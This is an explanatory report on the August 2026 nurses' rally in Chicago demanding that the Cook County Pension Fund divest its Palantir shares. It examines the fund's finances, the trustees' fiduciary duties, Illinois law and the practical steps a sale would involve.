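# The Nurses' Demand That the Cook County Pension Fund Sell Its Palantir Shares (August 2026)

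## The union, the company and the pension fund

On Thursday, August 27, 2026, members of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, rallied with allies outside the Cook County Pension Fund's office at 70 West Madison Street in Chicago. They demanded that the fund's retirement board, the trustees who decide how it invests, sell all its shares in Palantir, a data and AI company. The union put the holding at $28 million, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir*. It also organized protests against the company in seven other cities that day.

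The nurses are asking for divestment, which means selling an investment, and usually refusing to buy it again, because of what the company does. Palantir would not pay the fund anything, because the fund would sell its shares to other investors on the stock exchange. Divestment campaigns therefore mostly aim to hurt a company's reputation and to set an example for other investors.

### National Nurses United

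National Nurses United (NNU) has more than 225,000 members, according to *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, its press release for the August protests. NNU is an umbrella body whose affiliates include the California Nurses Association/National Nurses Organizing Committee and the nurses' associations of Michigan, Minnesota, New York State and Washington, D.C.

The Chicago affiliate, the National Nurses Organizing Committee, represents registered nurses at the University of Chicago's medical center, the Jesse Brown veterans' hospital and Cook County Health, the county government's hospital and clinic system. Only the county's nurses earn a Cook County pension, so a nurse from the university hospital who joined the rally would have no money in the fund from that job.

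NNU did not give, in its releases about the protests, the number of its members at Cook County Health. The county's budget offers a loose ceiling. Calia (2026), in *Cook County FY2026 Budget*, counted 7,693 full-time-equivalent positions in the health system, across all occupations, out of 23,171 in the county's operating funds. (Calia wrote the analysis for the Civic Federation, a Chicago group that follows local government finance.)

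County nurses had spoken publicly against Palantir before August. National Nurses United reported that Brenda Langford, a registered nurse at Cook County Health, spoke in July 2026 at a union protest that urged Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois to refuse the company's campaign contributions.

### Palantir

Palantir sells software that joins and analyzes large sets of data. Big organizations tend to keep their records in many separate systems, often with no common format or ID number. Suppose one agency has a woman's visa application, a second has her employer's name, and a network of roadside cameras has logged her license plate. Someone who opens any one of these files learns little. Software like Palantir's matches the entries about her and combines them into a single profile that a user can search. According to AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE),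 one of the two main US immigration enforcement agencies, has a Palantir system that does this with immigration and employment histories, biometric identification, family relationships, social media profiles and data from license plate readers.

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization, is a party to the dispute. It belongs to Purge Palantir, a coalition campaign that urges institutions to cut ties with the company, and its profile of Palantir is openly hostile. The profile is still useful for basics such as dates and products, and its account of the products draws on a list from Palantir's own chief technology officer. Gotham is for armed forces, intelligence services and police. Foundry is mainly for civilian and commercial work, such as managing a supply chain or predicting when equipment will fail. The Artificial Intelligence Platform adds a large language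 model, so users can query and command the other products in ordinary language. Palantir's staff work closely with each customer to adapt the software.

Alex Karp, now the chief executive, and the investor Peter Thiel founded Palantir in 2003, with $2 million from the CIA's venture capital arm, In-Q-Tel. Its shares began trading publicly in 2020. Governments still provide most of its revenue, with non-government clients accounting for 46% in 2025, by AFSC's figures. The Department of Defense is by far its biggest US federal customer. Other government customers include ICE, Israel's Ministry of Defense, Britain's National Health Service and police forces in several countries. Its private customers include hospital groups, Citi, AT&T, BP, Ferrari and Wendy's. NNU's complaints concern its business with the immigration agencies, the Israeli military and the hospitals.

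By August 2026 Palantir was one of the larger companies on the US stock market. It had joined the S&P 500, a list of 500 large American companies, in September 2024. New York's city and state pension funds had $900 million of exposure to the stock in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026). That is more than thirty times the Cook County figure.

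The share price also moves a lot. According to AFSC, it fell 14% in April 2026, during US attacks on Iran. A fall of that size would take almost $4 million off a $28 million holding, so the union's figure can only show what the shares were worth at one point in time.

### The Cook County Pension Fund

The fund's legal name is the County Employees' and Officers' Annuity and Benefit Fund of Cook County. Cook County contains Chicago and many of its suburbs, but the county government is separate from the city's and has its own hospitals, courts, jail and pension fund. According to its *Investment Policy Statement* (2020), the fund dates from January 1, 1926, and operates under the Illinois Pension Code. It pays retirement, death and disability benefits to county employees and to their surviving spouses, children and certain other dependents.

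The fund is a defined benefit plan, which means the employer promises each retiree a set pension for life, regardless of how the investments perform. A formula, usually based on salary and years of service, determines the amount. In a defined contribution plan such as a 401(k), each worker has an individual account and retires on whatever is in it.

Employees pay into the fund while they work, and the county also contributes. Calia put the county's contribution for fiscal 2026 at $581.2 million. Of this, $338.3 million comes from the county's general fund, backed by sales tax, and the rest comes from property tax and a state tax on business income. The trustees invest the contributions. According to the Civic Federation's *Cook County Pension Fund FY2023 Update* (2024), investment income supplies most of the money behind a pension over a typical career, so the choice of investments matters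 a good deal to whoever has to cover a shortfall.

The fund's assets cover only part of the pensions its members have already earned. Calia put that share, called the funded ratio, at 65.9%. This is low but well above the ratios of the City of Chicago's own funds, and the county fund's actuary expects it to reach 100% by 2047. In fiscal 2024 the fund had 18,320 working members and 19,856 people drawing benefits; before fiscal 2020, workers had outnumbered retirees. When fewer people pay in and more draw benefits, a fund depends more on its investment returns and on the employer.

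The fund's total assets are less certain. SWFI's *County Employees' and Officers' Annuity and Benefit Fund of Cook County*, an undated entry in a directory of large investors, lists them as $13,211,339,010. This is consistent with the Civic Federation's figures for the end of 2023, when the fund was $7.1 billion short, with assets equal to 65.9% of its liabilities on the smoothed measure that actuaries use. If $7.1 billion is the missing 34.1%, the liabilities were about $20.8 billion. At market prices the assets covered 62.6% of them, or about $13 billion.

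The $28 million in Palantir is roughly 0.2% of that total. Stock markets rose over the next two years, so the percentage was probably a little smaller by August 2026.

Nurses nonetheless talk about the money as theirs. *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026), a sympathetic report for the left-wing news site People's World, quoted a Cook County Hospital nurse of 15 years, identified only as Elizabeth, who wanted pension dollars to "be invested in our communities, not be used for war." Her view of the money is understandable, because part of it came out of nurses' paychecks and the county's part is pay that they have earned and will collect later. The trustees must also use the assets exclusively for members' benefit and the costs of running the fund. Under the 2020 policy, employees and retirees elect seven of the nine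 trustees, including two from the county's Forest Preserve District, and the county's comptroller and treasurer or their designees fill the other two seats.

Financially, though, "our money" is only partly right. A member of a defined benefit plan is promised a pension and does not own a share of the portfolio. Elizabeth's pension would stay the same if Palantir's shares doubled, and also if they became worthless, because the Illinois constitution protects public pension benefits from cuts. In the second case the fund would lose $28 million, about 5% of what the county contributes each year, and county taxpayers would have to make up the loss over time through a budget that also pays for the nurses' hospitals. The nurses therefore have little of their own to gain or lose on the stock. Their claim makes more sense as one about responsibility, since the fund invests on their behalf and they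 do not want it to own Palantir for them.

### Funds with similar names

Several other public funds in Illinois are easy to mistake for this one. Harrison reports that Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network told the rally that the "State of Illinois Pension Board" now had three times as much money in Palantir as in 2025. Marajda was evidently talking about the Illinois State Board of Investment (ISBI), which manages pension money for state employees. ISBI had about $30.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to unaudited figures in its *Defined Benefit Plan Investment Information as of December 31, 2025* (2026).

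The Palestinian Community Network has a separate campaign against ISBI. A month after the nurses' rally, Lamkin (2026) reported in *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* that the network had protested at the board's quarterly meetings for two years over investments in military suppliers, including Palantir and Motorola. The tripling is not evidence about the county fund's Palantir shares, whatever ISBI did with its own.

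The Chicago Teachers' Pension Fund (CTPF) covers teachers in the city's public schools. It is close in size to the county fund, with about $14.9 billion invested on June 30, 2026 (CTPF, 2026). An officer of the Chicago Teachers Union also spoke about pension dollars at the nurses' rally.

The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund (IMRF) is far larger. Its *2025 Popular Annual Financial Report* lists a portfolio of $61.7 billion at the end of 2025. IMRF serves local governments across the state, but not the Cook County government, and has a separate board of eight trustees, according to its *2025 Annual Comprehensive Financial Report*. The Cook County retirement board has no power over any of these three portfolios.

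### Fiduciary duty, index funds and shareholder engagement

Trustees who receive a demand like the nurses' have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to manage the fund prudently and only for the benefit of its members. The Cook County Pension Fund's 2020 policy describes the standard as the care and skill that "a prudent expert would use in a similar enterprise," and requires the trustees to spread the investments to limit the risk of large losses. Whatever they think of Palantir, the trustees therefore need a reason that fits this duty, whether they sell the shares or keep them.

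A pension fund may own a stock that nobody there picked because it invests through an index fund, which holds every company in a published list in set proportions. Funds that copy the S&P 500 have automatically held Palantir since September 2024. An investor who wants to exclude Palantir has to find a fund that follows a different list or pay a manager to run a version without it. Selling the shares is much simpler when a manager picked them individually.

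The main alternative to divestment is shareholder engagement, which means keeping the shares and using letters, meetings and votes to change how a company behaves. In February 2026, New York's funds questioned Palantir about its business with ICE and the Department of Homeland Security while still holding the stock, Bloomberg Government reported. Supporters of engagement point out that a fund that sells gives up its votes and its standing to ask questions, and that the next owner may not care how the company behaves. Supporters of divestment doubt that a company will drop a valuable contract because a shareholder wrote to it, and they do not want to profit from the contract in the meantime.

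The case for engagement looks weaker for Cook County than for New York, since a $28 million shareholder has much less influence than a $900 million one. Engagement would also be harder in practice because, under the 2020 policy, the fund's outside investment managers vote its shares and must do so in line with its long-term interest. Trustees who wanted to use those votes to press Palantir would have to work through the managers or change the policy.

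## The rally in Chicago and what the nurses asked for

National Nurses United scheduled the rally for noon at the pension fund's building in the Loop, Chicago's downtown business district. Its *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Chicago* gave supporters the location only after they signed up. Harrison reports that the crowd chanted "No ICE, no war, no Palantir!" and blocked West Madison Street for about 15 minutes.

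According to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’*, released after the event, nurses stopped traffic in all eight cities as an act of civil disobedience. The union did not mention any arrests. It reported "hundreds" of nurses across the eight cities but gave no number for Chicago, so the crowd on Madison Street could have been a few dozen people or a couple of hundred.

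The union wrote that nurses in each city placed 50 pairs of baby shoes in the street, one pair for every ten babies detained since President Trump returned to office. They also held large red umbrellas with eyes on them to show that nurses were watching Palantir. By the union's count, federal agents have also detained 6,000 children, and the nurses displayed enlarged copies of notes that some of them wrote. These totals cover all the babies and children held by ICE and by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the other main immigration enforcement agency. The union did not say how many of them were found with Palantir's software, and it may not know.

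Most of the detail about Chicago comes from Harrison's report. Lenny Lamkin, who shares the byline and took the photographs, is described elsewhere by People's World as an Illinois activist. Anyone at the rally could easily observe the 15 minutes and the chant, so Lamkin's activism is no reason to doubt them. The report's claims about Palantir call for more care, both because of that activism and because the report presents most of the union's charges as settled fact. The caption to Fox 32 Chicago's video, *Chicago nurses protest Palantir, demand pension fund divestment*, separately confirms that nurses protested in the city and called on the county's fund to divest.

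### The demand and the $28 million

Fox 32 Chicago's preview of the rally has the clearest wording of the demand. The nurses wanted the trustees to "fully divest" the $28 million that the union "says is currently invested in Palantir." Fox 32 attributed the whole story to National Nurses United and did not report a date for the figure or a document supporting it.

The union's national publications do not mention the pension fund or the $28 million. In its releases before and after the protests and on its Chicago sign-up page, the union addresses its demands to hospitals and elected officials. It presumably gave Fox 32 the number in a separate notice to Chicago newsrooms. Harrison, who was writing for sympathetic readers and had good reason to use a striking number, wrote only that the fund had "millions of dollars" in Palantir.

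The $28 million figure could still be right, since a union with members in the fund could have got it from a list of the fund's investments, a public records request or a trustee. But if it came from a list, it may be out of date. Such lists often come out months after the date they describe, so "currently" could refer to the previous winter, when the share price and the number of shares were different. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only shares in the fund's own name or includes its portion of any index funds that hold Palantir.

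"Fully divest" suggests that the nurses wanted the fund to sell all its Palantir shares, however it held them. As Fox 32 reported it, the demand had no deadline and did not cover whether the fund could buy Palantir again later or whether the board should write a general rule about companies that work for ICE. Trustees would have to settle all three points before voting on a motion.

The union may have sent the board a letter with more detail, but its releases and sign-up page mention no letter, petition or earlier request to the trustees. The closest thing to an earlier request was the July protest directed at Senator Durbin, but in the remarks that National Nurses United published from it, the county nurse Brenda Langford did not ask her pension fund for anything. On the available record, the trustees first heard this demand from a crowd outside their building, though they may well have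 heard it earlier in private.

Fox 32 asked Palantir for comment and was still waiting when it published. It did not report asking the pension fund.

### The speakers

Harrison names five people who spoke at the rally or to People's World. Only the nurse identified as Elizabeth had an obvious personal connection to the fund. The others came from a religious labor group, the teachers' union, a Palestinian organization and a graduate students' union.

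Elizabeth blamed Palantir for thousands of children "disappearing into ICE detention centers" and for thousands of children killed in Gaza. She also accused hospital executives of rushing to replace clinical judgment with untested technology, including in decisions about how many nurses a unit needs. This complaint closely matches a sentence in the release National Nurses United issued before the rally, just after a passage on the hospital company HCA. It is best read as the union's general position. In the remarks Harrison quotes, Elizabeth does not say that her own hospital uses Palantir.

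Vicky Kurzydlo, the recording secretary of the Chicago Teachers Union, told People's World that teachers and nurses both look after people, and that Palantir does the opposite by mining data without permission in order to track down immigrants. She added that pension money could go to education and health care instead of ICE and war.

Elizabeth had made a similar point about investing in "our communities," and it is the weakest part of either speaker's case. Selling the shares would not free any money for schools or clinics, because the trustees would have to reinvest the proceeds for the fund's members. They could buy bonds that pay for a new school or hospital, but pension funds seldom want those. Such bonds usually pay less interest in return for a tax break, which doesn't help a pension fund because it pays no tax anyway. The speakers may have been talking about public priorities in general,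 but the trustees could at least consider a proposal to sell the Palantir shares, and they could not consider one to spend the proceeds on health care.

Kurzydlo probably knows this better than most people at the rally, because she is almost certainly a pension trustee herself. Chicago Teachers' Pension Fund's *CTPF Board of Trustees Adopts Resolution Supporting Inclusion of CPS* (2026) lists a Trustee Vicki Kurzydlo in the caption of a group photograph of the board from July. In *Vicki Kurzydlo, Teacher Trustee Candidate*, Kurzydlo described more than 30 years in the city's public schools and a seat on the Chicago Teachers Union's executive board. Harrison spells the first name differently, and neither page gives the title of recording secretary, but it would be odd if the union's leadership had included two people with such similar names.

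If she is the same person, one of the speakers was also a trustee of the teachers' fund, with a fiduciary duty over its money. She could raise Palantir with that fund's board but had no vote on the county's shares. Harrison identified her only by her union post, so readers would not have learned that a sitting trustee of another Chicago fund supported the nurses. Nothing suggests that she spoke for the teachers' fund's board, so her appearance does not show that the fund supported them.

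Husam Marajda, the spokesperson for the Palestinian Community Network, invited the crowd to a demonstration at the state pension board's offices on September 28. Lamkin counted close to 100 people at that protest, and the board let 20 of them inside. Lamkin lists the Democratic Socialists of America, Chicago Peace Action and the Illinois Green Party among the organizations there, but not the nurses' union. The two campaigns evidently share some speakers and a target, but there is less evidence that they share members.

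Theo Clifford is the president of United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (UE) Local 1122, which represents graduate workers at Northwestern University, just north of Chicago. In the part of the speech that UE (2026) published, Clifford said that a deal Northwestern signed with the federal government in 2025 had "tightened the noose of surveillance" on the nearly one third of the local's workers who are not US citizens. Like the nurses, the graduate workers accuse a large employer of helping the government watch immigrants. In its article, UE told its members that the day's protests were about hospital staffing and deportations, and did not mention the pension fund.

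The fifth was Pastor Worthington, a leader of Arise, which Harrison describes as a faith-based labor organization. He said his faith required him to love his neighbor and to oppose "dehumanization in this country and in Palestine." His argument is purely moral, so it does not depend on the stock's performance or on whether a sale would change anything at Palantir. For the same reason, it gives little help to a trustee who has to justify the sale as good for the members.

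### The mayor's order on city contractors

The day before the rally, Mayor Brandon Johnson signed an order about companies that profit from immigration raids. He signed it at the offices of Arise Chicago, apparently Worthington's organization. The order addresses a different issue from the nurses' demand, so it was not a first win for them, despite the timing and the shared ally.

The Chicago City Clerk's *Executive Orders* lists Mayor Johnson's order as Executive Order 2026-6, "Establishing Ethical Procurement Standards to Protect Taxpayers and Our Communities." It sets conditions for companies that want to sell goods or services to the city. According to WTTW News' *Mayor Johnson Signs Executive Order Targeting Firms Profiting From Immigration Raids* (2026), contractors must certify that they have not committed a public integrity, discrimination or wage theft violation in the previous five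 years. They must also disclose whether they earned more than $500,000 from governments or law enforcement agencies in that period, and whether anyone has investigated them for civil rights violations connected to that work.

The order gave the city's chief procurement officer 90 days, until November 24, to write the detailed rules. Many existing contractors had 60 days to make their disclosures, according to WBBM Newsradio's *Mayor OKs new rules for companies wanting Chicago contracts*. A task force of up to 12 members will be able to propose further standards, The Center Square reported.

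Accounts differ on whether working for ICE is enough to lose a city contract. In the People's World article *Chicago Mayor Johnson*, Gruenberg (2026) wrote that companies that cooperate with ICE will get no city contracts or cash worth at least $500,000, and that the bans should start in late January. *Chicago mayor demands companies reveal whether leaders ‘reflect diversity’ for city contracts* (2026), a Fox News Digital report that the radio station KOTA republished, states that business with ICE alone is not on the list of disqualifying offenses.

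The Fox News version is more convincing. It fits the terms that WTTW News and The Center Square describe, in which $500,000 is the level of government income that a company has to disclose. Gruenberg seems to have turned this threshold for disclosure into a threshold for a ban. Fox News also had no obvious reason to make the order sound milder, in a story that gave a lot of room to the Department of Homeland Security's anger about it. (A spokesperson for the department called Johnson "a sanctuary politician who bullies American companies with money that isn't his.")

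The disclosures could still cause a company to lose business later. WTTW News reports that the rules are meant to give Chicago a legal basis for turning away firms accused but not convicted of wrongdoing. A company that works for ICE might therefore lose a contract because of a civil rights complaint over that work. Johnson said it was not yet clear how the order would affect current contracts, according to WBBM Newsradio.

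Not With Our Money, the campaign that joined the mayor at the signing, wants local governments to stop hiring companies that help with deportations. Its spokesperson, Dorian Warren, told reporters that "every raid has vendors." The campaign counted 42 firms that do business with ICE and hold Chicago contracts, worth $3.19 billion in all. WTTW News gave the example of AECOM, an engineering firm leading the modernization of O'Hare Airport.

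WTTW News, WBBM Newsradio and The Center Square do not mention Palantir in their reports. They describe the order as setting general conditions without naming companies. Those conditions would affect Palantir only if it had or wanted a city contract. If it bid for one, it would have to disclose its government income, which is thousands of times the $500,000 threshold. Its ICE contracts alone would not disqualify it.

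The order does not apply to the pension fund's shares. It covers purchases by the City of Chicago. The nurses were asking about the investments of a Cook County fund, and the mayor has no seat on that fund's board. A trustee who fully agreed with the order would still need a separate reason, under a different law, to sell the Palantir shares.

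## The retirement board's response and its power to sell

By early December 2026, no public reply from the retirement board had surfaced. Harrison quotes no trustee or official of the fund, and Fox 32 Chicago mentions asking only Palantir for comment, so perhaps no reporter asked the board.

This silence is weak evidence of a refusal. The trustees take positions by voting at meetings, so a trustee who answered the nurses in the press would speak only for themselves. The fund can also be slow to publish its minutes. Dakota's *Cook County Commits $130M to PE, Swaps Russell for Rhumbline*, a trade news item from November 26, 2024, relied on "recently released" minutes of a September 5 meeting, almost twelve weeks earlier. At that pace, minutes from September 2026 would have come out around the end of November, and those of a November or December meeting would not appear until 2027. The trustees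 may also have answered the union privately.

A month after the rally, protesters got a cold reception at the state's investment board (ISBI), but that board does not speak for the county. Lamkin reports that they had hoped to confront Illinois State Treasurer Michael Frerichs, ISBI's vice chair, who did not appear. Frerichs has no seat on the Cook County board, whose members include the Cook County Treasurer, a different official.

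### Who decides

Under the Cook County Pension Fund's 2020 investment policy, the retirement board has "original and exclusive jurisdiction" over the fund, including its investments. The county's elected leaders therefore cannot order a sale, although state lawmakers could change the law that governs the board.

Of the nine trustees, three are county employees and two are county retirees. One employee and one retiree come from the Forest Preserve District, which manages the county's public woodland, and the two county offices fill the remaining seats. This was the board's make-up at the end of 2020 and may have changed since.

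If a simple majority is enough, the five trustees drawn from county employees and retirees could approve a sale without any other votes. The union's members at Cook County Health could therefore pursue a sale by backing a candidate for one of the employee seats, as well as by protesting on Madison Street. A nurse on the board could probably vote on Palantir, because the policy bars trustees from voting only when a decision is likely to bring a "direct, measurable gain" to them, their employer or their immediate family. Selling $28 million of a widely traded stock is unlikely to do that.

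Winning a seat would not guarantee a sale, because an elected trustee has to act for all the members, including those who work in the county's jail and courts as well as its hospitals. Some members probably don't object to Palantir, and some may approve of its work for ICE.

The same nine people also run a smaller fund for the Forest Preserve District, according to the Cook County Pension Fund's *Report to the Governor and General Assembly* (2021). The two funds often report their investments together, so the union's $28 million figure may include both funds' shares. The smaller fund had $189 million at the end of 2022, against $11.8 billion in the county fund, according to the Cook County Pension Fund's *Illinois-Based Firm Utilization Report* (2023). If both held the same mix of stocks, the Forest Preserve fund's share of the Palantir stake would be less than $500,000.

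### How the fund probably came to own Palantir

The trustees decide how much money goes into each type of investment and hire outside firms to buy the shares, so they do not normally pick stocks themselves. In 2020 they aimed to have 33% of the fund in US stocks and allowed a range of 29% to 37%.

The fund's assets have grown from the $13.2 billion listed in an investor directory to $14.8 billion on March 31, 2026, according to Mackanych (2026) in *Cook County commits $150m to Pantheon’s fifth global infrastructure fund*. If the 33% target for US stocks still applies, the fund has about $4.9 billion in them.

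Rhumbline Advisers, one of the fund's managers, had an account measured against the S&P 500 in 2020. Dakota calls Rhumbline the fund's "passive equity manager," meaning that it copies an index. In 2024 the fund moved another $585 million from Russell Investments to Rhumbline to track a growth index, a list of large companies whose profits investors expect to rise quickly.

Most of the other US managers that the fund named in 2020 were unlikely to buy Palantir. Several specialized in small and medium-sized companies. Great Lakes Advisors looks for value stocks, which are priced low relative to the company's profits or assets, and few investors would describe Palantir that way. The fund approved moving $598 million to Great Lakes in 2025, according to Dakota's *September 2025 Public Pension Brief* (2025). The index accounts are therefore the most likely source of the Palantir shares.

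Whether index accounts could explain the whole $28 million stake depends on Palantir's weight, meaning its share of the total value of the companies in the index. At a weight of 0.6%, the fund would need about $4.7 billion in index accounts, close to everything it has in US stocks, to hold $28 million of Palantir. At 0.8%, it would need $3.5 billion. If the weight were 0.4%, it would need $7 billion, which is more than it has in US stocks, so someone must have chosen to buy at least part of the stake.

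The fund's own reports allow a slightly better estimate. At the end of 2022, firms based outside Illinois managed 70% of the fund's US stocks, according to its report on its use of Illinois firms. Rhumbline was in that group, while the Illinois managers mostly bought value stocks or smaller companies. If the split was similar in 2026, the index accounts held at most $3.4 billion, and at a weight of 0.6% they would contain about $21 million of Palantir. The growth index probably adds a few million more, because it leaves out slower-growing companies and gives the rest a bigger weight.

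Index investing therefore probably explains most of the stake and may explain all of it. This inference rests on an assumed weight and an old division of the money. The fund's current list of holdings, sorted by manager, would quickly settle the question. If the inference is right, nobody at the fund or its managers decided that Palantir was a good investment, so there is no stock picker for the nurses to persuade, and only the board could remove the stock.

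### The prudent-person duty

The Illinois General Assembly's *Duties of fiduciaries*, section 1-109 of the state's Pension Code, sets out the trustees' fiduciary duty, which applies whatever companies a fund owns. The part most relevant to the nurses' demand requires trustees to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries."

The standard dates from 1982. Until then, Illinois limited what public pension funds could buy, according to *1.3 Fiduciary Duties*, a guide from the Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund. State lawmakers removed those limits and adopted the approach of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the federal law for private pensions. Trustees now have more freedom to choose investments, but they must be able to defend how and why they made each decision.

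It would be very hard to argue that this duty forbids every sale of Palantir shares. Funds routinely sell stocks. IMRF sold 45,887 Palantir shares in the last quarter of 2025, almost a third of what it had reported owning, according to MarketBeat's *Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund Has $18.26 Million Stock Holdings in Palantir Technologies* (2026). If an investment firm managing money for the Cook County fund had picked Palantir and now thought it too expensive, the firm could sell every share without asking the trustees.

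The duty does not require a sale either, unless holding the stock is imprudent. Palantir makes up about 0.2% of the fund, and the trustees' own guidelines let a stock manager put up to 10% of an account in one company. Copying the S&P 500 is also a very conventional way to invest. The comparison with other trustees also favors keeping the shares. The investigative news site Sludge asked eight state pension funds about their Palantir stock, and none said it was considering divestment (*These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir*, 2026).

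The nurses want the fund to sell because Palantir helps ICE deport people, but that reason has nothing to do with paying pensions. Even trustees who privately agreed with the nurses would need to give a different reason on the record for selling.

The trustees could give a financial reason for selling. Palantir depends on government contracts, which a new administration could cancel, and hospitals or foreign governments might drop the company to avoid protests like this one. But other investors know about these risks too, so the share price should already reflect them to some extent. The contracts that the nurses object to also bring in money. And trustees who pay a firm to copy an index have more or less accepted that they can't tell which stocks are overpriced, so they would have to explain why Palantir was an exception.

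A more promising argument is that the trustees can expect to do just as well with other stocks, so they could take the nurses' objections into account without hurting the members. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads "solely." On a strict reading, trustees may not consider outside goals even to choose between two equally good investments, while a looser reading allows it as long as the members' interests come first. The board would want its lawyers' opinion before relying on the looser reading.

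Trustees also have personal reasons to be careful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Liability for Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, section 1-114 of the same code, makes fiduciaries liable for breaching their duties. The fund reduces this risk in its 2020 policy by promising to cover trustees' reasonable costs in lawsuits over their work. Still, a trustee who does nothing about Palantir keeps a stock that most large funds hold, and is much less likely to be sued than one who leads a sale.

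### The sustainability factors

The nurses can also cite the Illinois General Assembly's *Investment sustainability*, section 1-113.17 of the Pension Code, which requires every public pension fund to have a written policy with sustainability factors for its board to consider. The factors include corporate governance, the environment, social capital, human capital and a company's business model. Social capital usually means a company's relations with its customers and the public, including how it treats their privacy, so complaints about Palantir's handling of personal data would fit there.

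The requirement came with the Illinois Sustainable Investing Act, which took effect on January 1, 2020. The contents page of the Cook County Pension Fund's 2018 policy lists no section on the subject. The 2020 policy has one, and it commits the board to "regularly consider" such factors.

The Act's definition of "sustainability" covers only factors that could make a real financial difference to an investment's safety or performance, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles. The law therefore gives a narrower power than the word may suggest. An invasion of privacy counts if it may cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit or a lost customer, but one that is profitable and likely to stay so is hard to bring under the definition, however wrong it is.

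Pension trustees must also consider the factors "within the bounds of financial and fiduciary prudence." The commentary calls these words an important limitation. The parallel sentence about the state treasurer's investment policy lists the same factors in almost the same language but omits these words. The Illinois General Assembly apparently wanted to ensure that the new rule would not loosen the old duty for pension funds.

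The passage that best supports the nurses is in the Act's statement of purpose. Lawmakers wanted public investors to use the factors to raise returns, reduce risk, and "contribute to a more just, accountable, and sustainable State of Illinois" (Illinois General Assembly, *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes*, 2023). A trustee could quote this last aim in favor of a sale, but the others are mainly financial, and a general aim is unlikely to override a specific limit on pension trustees.

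The law thus requires the board to consider such factors but leaves the conclusion to the trustees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Findings and purpose* calls it a duty of public agencies to "recognize and evaluate" them. The nurses could use this to make a more modest demand than divestment, by asking the trustees to disclose publicly whether they or their managers have ever assessed the legal and political risks in Palantir's business. The board would find this much harder to refuse.

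The board might not have much to publish, because a manager that copies an index does not evaluate each company. Any assessment would have to happen when the board chooses the manager or the index. Since January 2024, another part of the Illinois General Assembly's Act has required investment managers to describe how they consider sustainability factors before a public fund awards them a contract. The board was looking for a firm to oversee up to $350 million through other managers, with proposals due on January 9, 2026, according to Callan's *Cook County Pension Fund*, a notice from the fund's investment consultant. The applicants should have had to make that disclosure, and the union could ask to see it.

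### The Sudan policy

The Cook County Pension Fund has one precedent for avoiding companies because of what they do. Under its 2020 policy, its managers must not buy shares in companies listed as having ties to Sudan. An outside service compiles the list, and the managers must report every quarter on whether they have complied.

The trustees cited the US government's finding that Sudan sponsored terrorism and genocide, and the Illinois legislature's finding that investments there were "inherently and unduly risky, and against public policy." Relying on both, the board found that investing in companies doing business in Sudan was not in the economic interests of the fund's members. This turned a moral and political objection into a financial one, which the trustees could act on without departing from their duty.

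This would be much harder to do with Palantir, because the US government is a major customer and is unlikely to declare the company a risk to investors. State lawmakers could do so, and a law would protect the trustees better than any argument about reputation. But NNU has not reported asking for one, though it addresses many of its other demands to elected officials.

The Sudan rule also falls short of the nurses' demand that the fund "fully divest." A manager that already owns shares in a company on the service's list may keep them but may not buy more. If the service adds a company to the list later, the manager must notify the board in writing but still need not sell. The same rule for Palantir would let managers keep the whole $28 million stake. If they kept it, the stake would gradually become a smaller part of a growing fund, unless Palantir's share price rose faster than the fund's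 other investments. That might suit trustees looking for a compromise.

The trustees have probably changed their investment policy since 2020. They planned to review the fund's asset allocation every three to five years, and Mackanych reports a 2% target for infrastructure that is not in the 2020 version. The Sudan rule may have changed too, or the board may have added a rule that covers a company like Palantir. Union members could ask the fund or the state's Department of Insurance for the current policy, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Investment policies*, section 1-113.6 of the Pension Code, requires boards to file any new policy with the department within 30 days.

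### How a sale would work

The first step would be to get Palantir onto a meeting agenda, which the fund's staff prepare. Investment policy then goes through an investment committee, to which all nine trustees belong. The trustees would probably ask the staff and Callan for a report on the cost and legal risk, vote on a recommendation as the committee, and vote again as the board.

The next step depends on how the fund owns the shares. If a manager chose them, the board would add Palantir to the restrictions in that firm's guidelines, and the firm would sell the shares and buy something else. The firm could sell the $28 million stake in a day, because that is a small order for Palantir stock. At the share price at the end of 2025, the stake would have been about 158,000 shares. Vanguard owned 215 million at the time, according to MarketBeat.

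An index account takes more work. Under the fund's 2020 policy, the manager of such an account is expected to "replicate the associated index," which a version without Palantir would not quite do. The board would have to write an exception and agree on any extra fee with Rhumbline. The account's returns would then differ from the index's. If Palantir, at a weight of 0.6%, beat the other stocks by 50 percentage points in a year, the account would trail the index by about 0.3 points, or $3 million for every $1 billion invested. The trustees would also need to compare Rhumbline with an index that excluded Palantir, so that they did not hold the firm responsible for the effects of their own decision.

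Palantir shares would be hardest to sell if they were held in a pooled fund, where many investors put their money into a single portfolio. The 2020 policy accepts that the portfolio's own rules then apply. Cook County could not ask for the removal of one stock that the other investors were happy to own, so it would have to take all its money out and find another fund. However, the policy's guidelines for copying a US stock index are for separate accounts, in which the pension fund is the only investor. The S&P 500 account is probably one of these, which would make the nurses' demand easier to meet.

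The county fund might still hold a few Palantir shares indirectly. Its managers of US stocks are allowed to put up to 10% of an account into exchange-traded funds, which are pooled funds that trade like a stock, and it also invests in hedge funds through other firms. Either kind of fund could own some Palantir. The board would have to decide whether "fully" covered these holdings, and it might reasonably decide that the last few thousand dollars were not worth tracking down.

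Deciding whether to sell the shares would take far longer than selling them. When the Chicago Teachers' Pension Fund considered selling its fossil fuel investments, its trustees voted in October 2021 to formalize a commitment to study the idea. Callan, which also advised that fund, worked on the study with the staff. The trustees attended educational sessions in January and March 2022 and approved a statement of investment beliefs in April. In August, ten months after the first vote, they voted in committee to recommend divestment to the full board. If the Cook County trustees started a similar study in September 2026 and kept the same pace, they would reach the committee vote in about July 2027. They could move faster if they wanted to, because one company is simpler to study than a whole industry.

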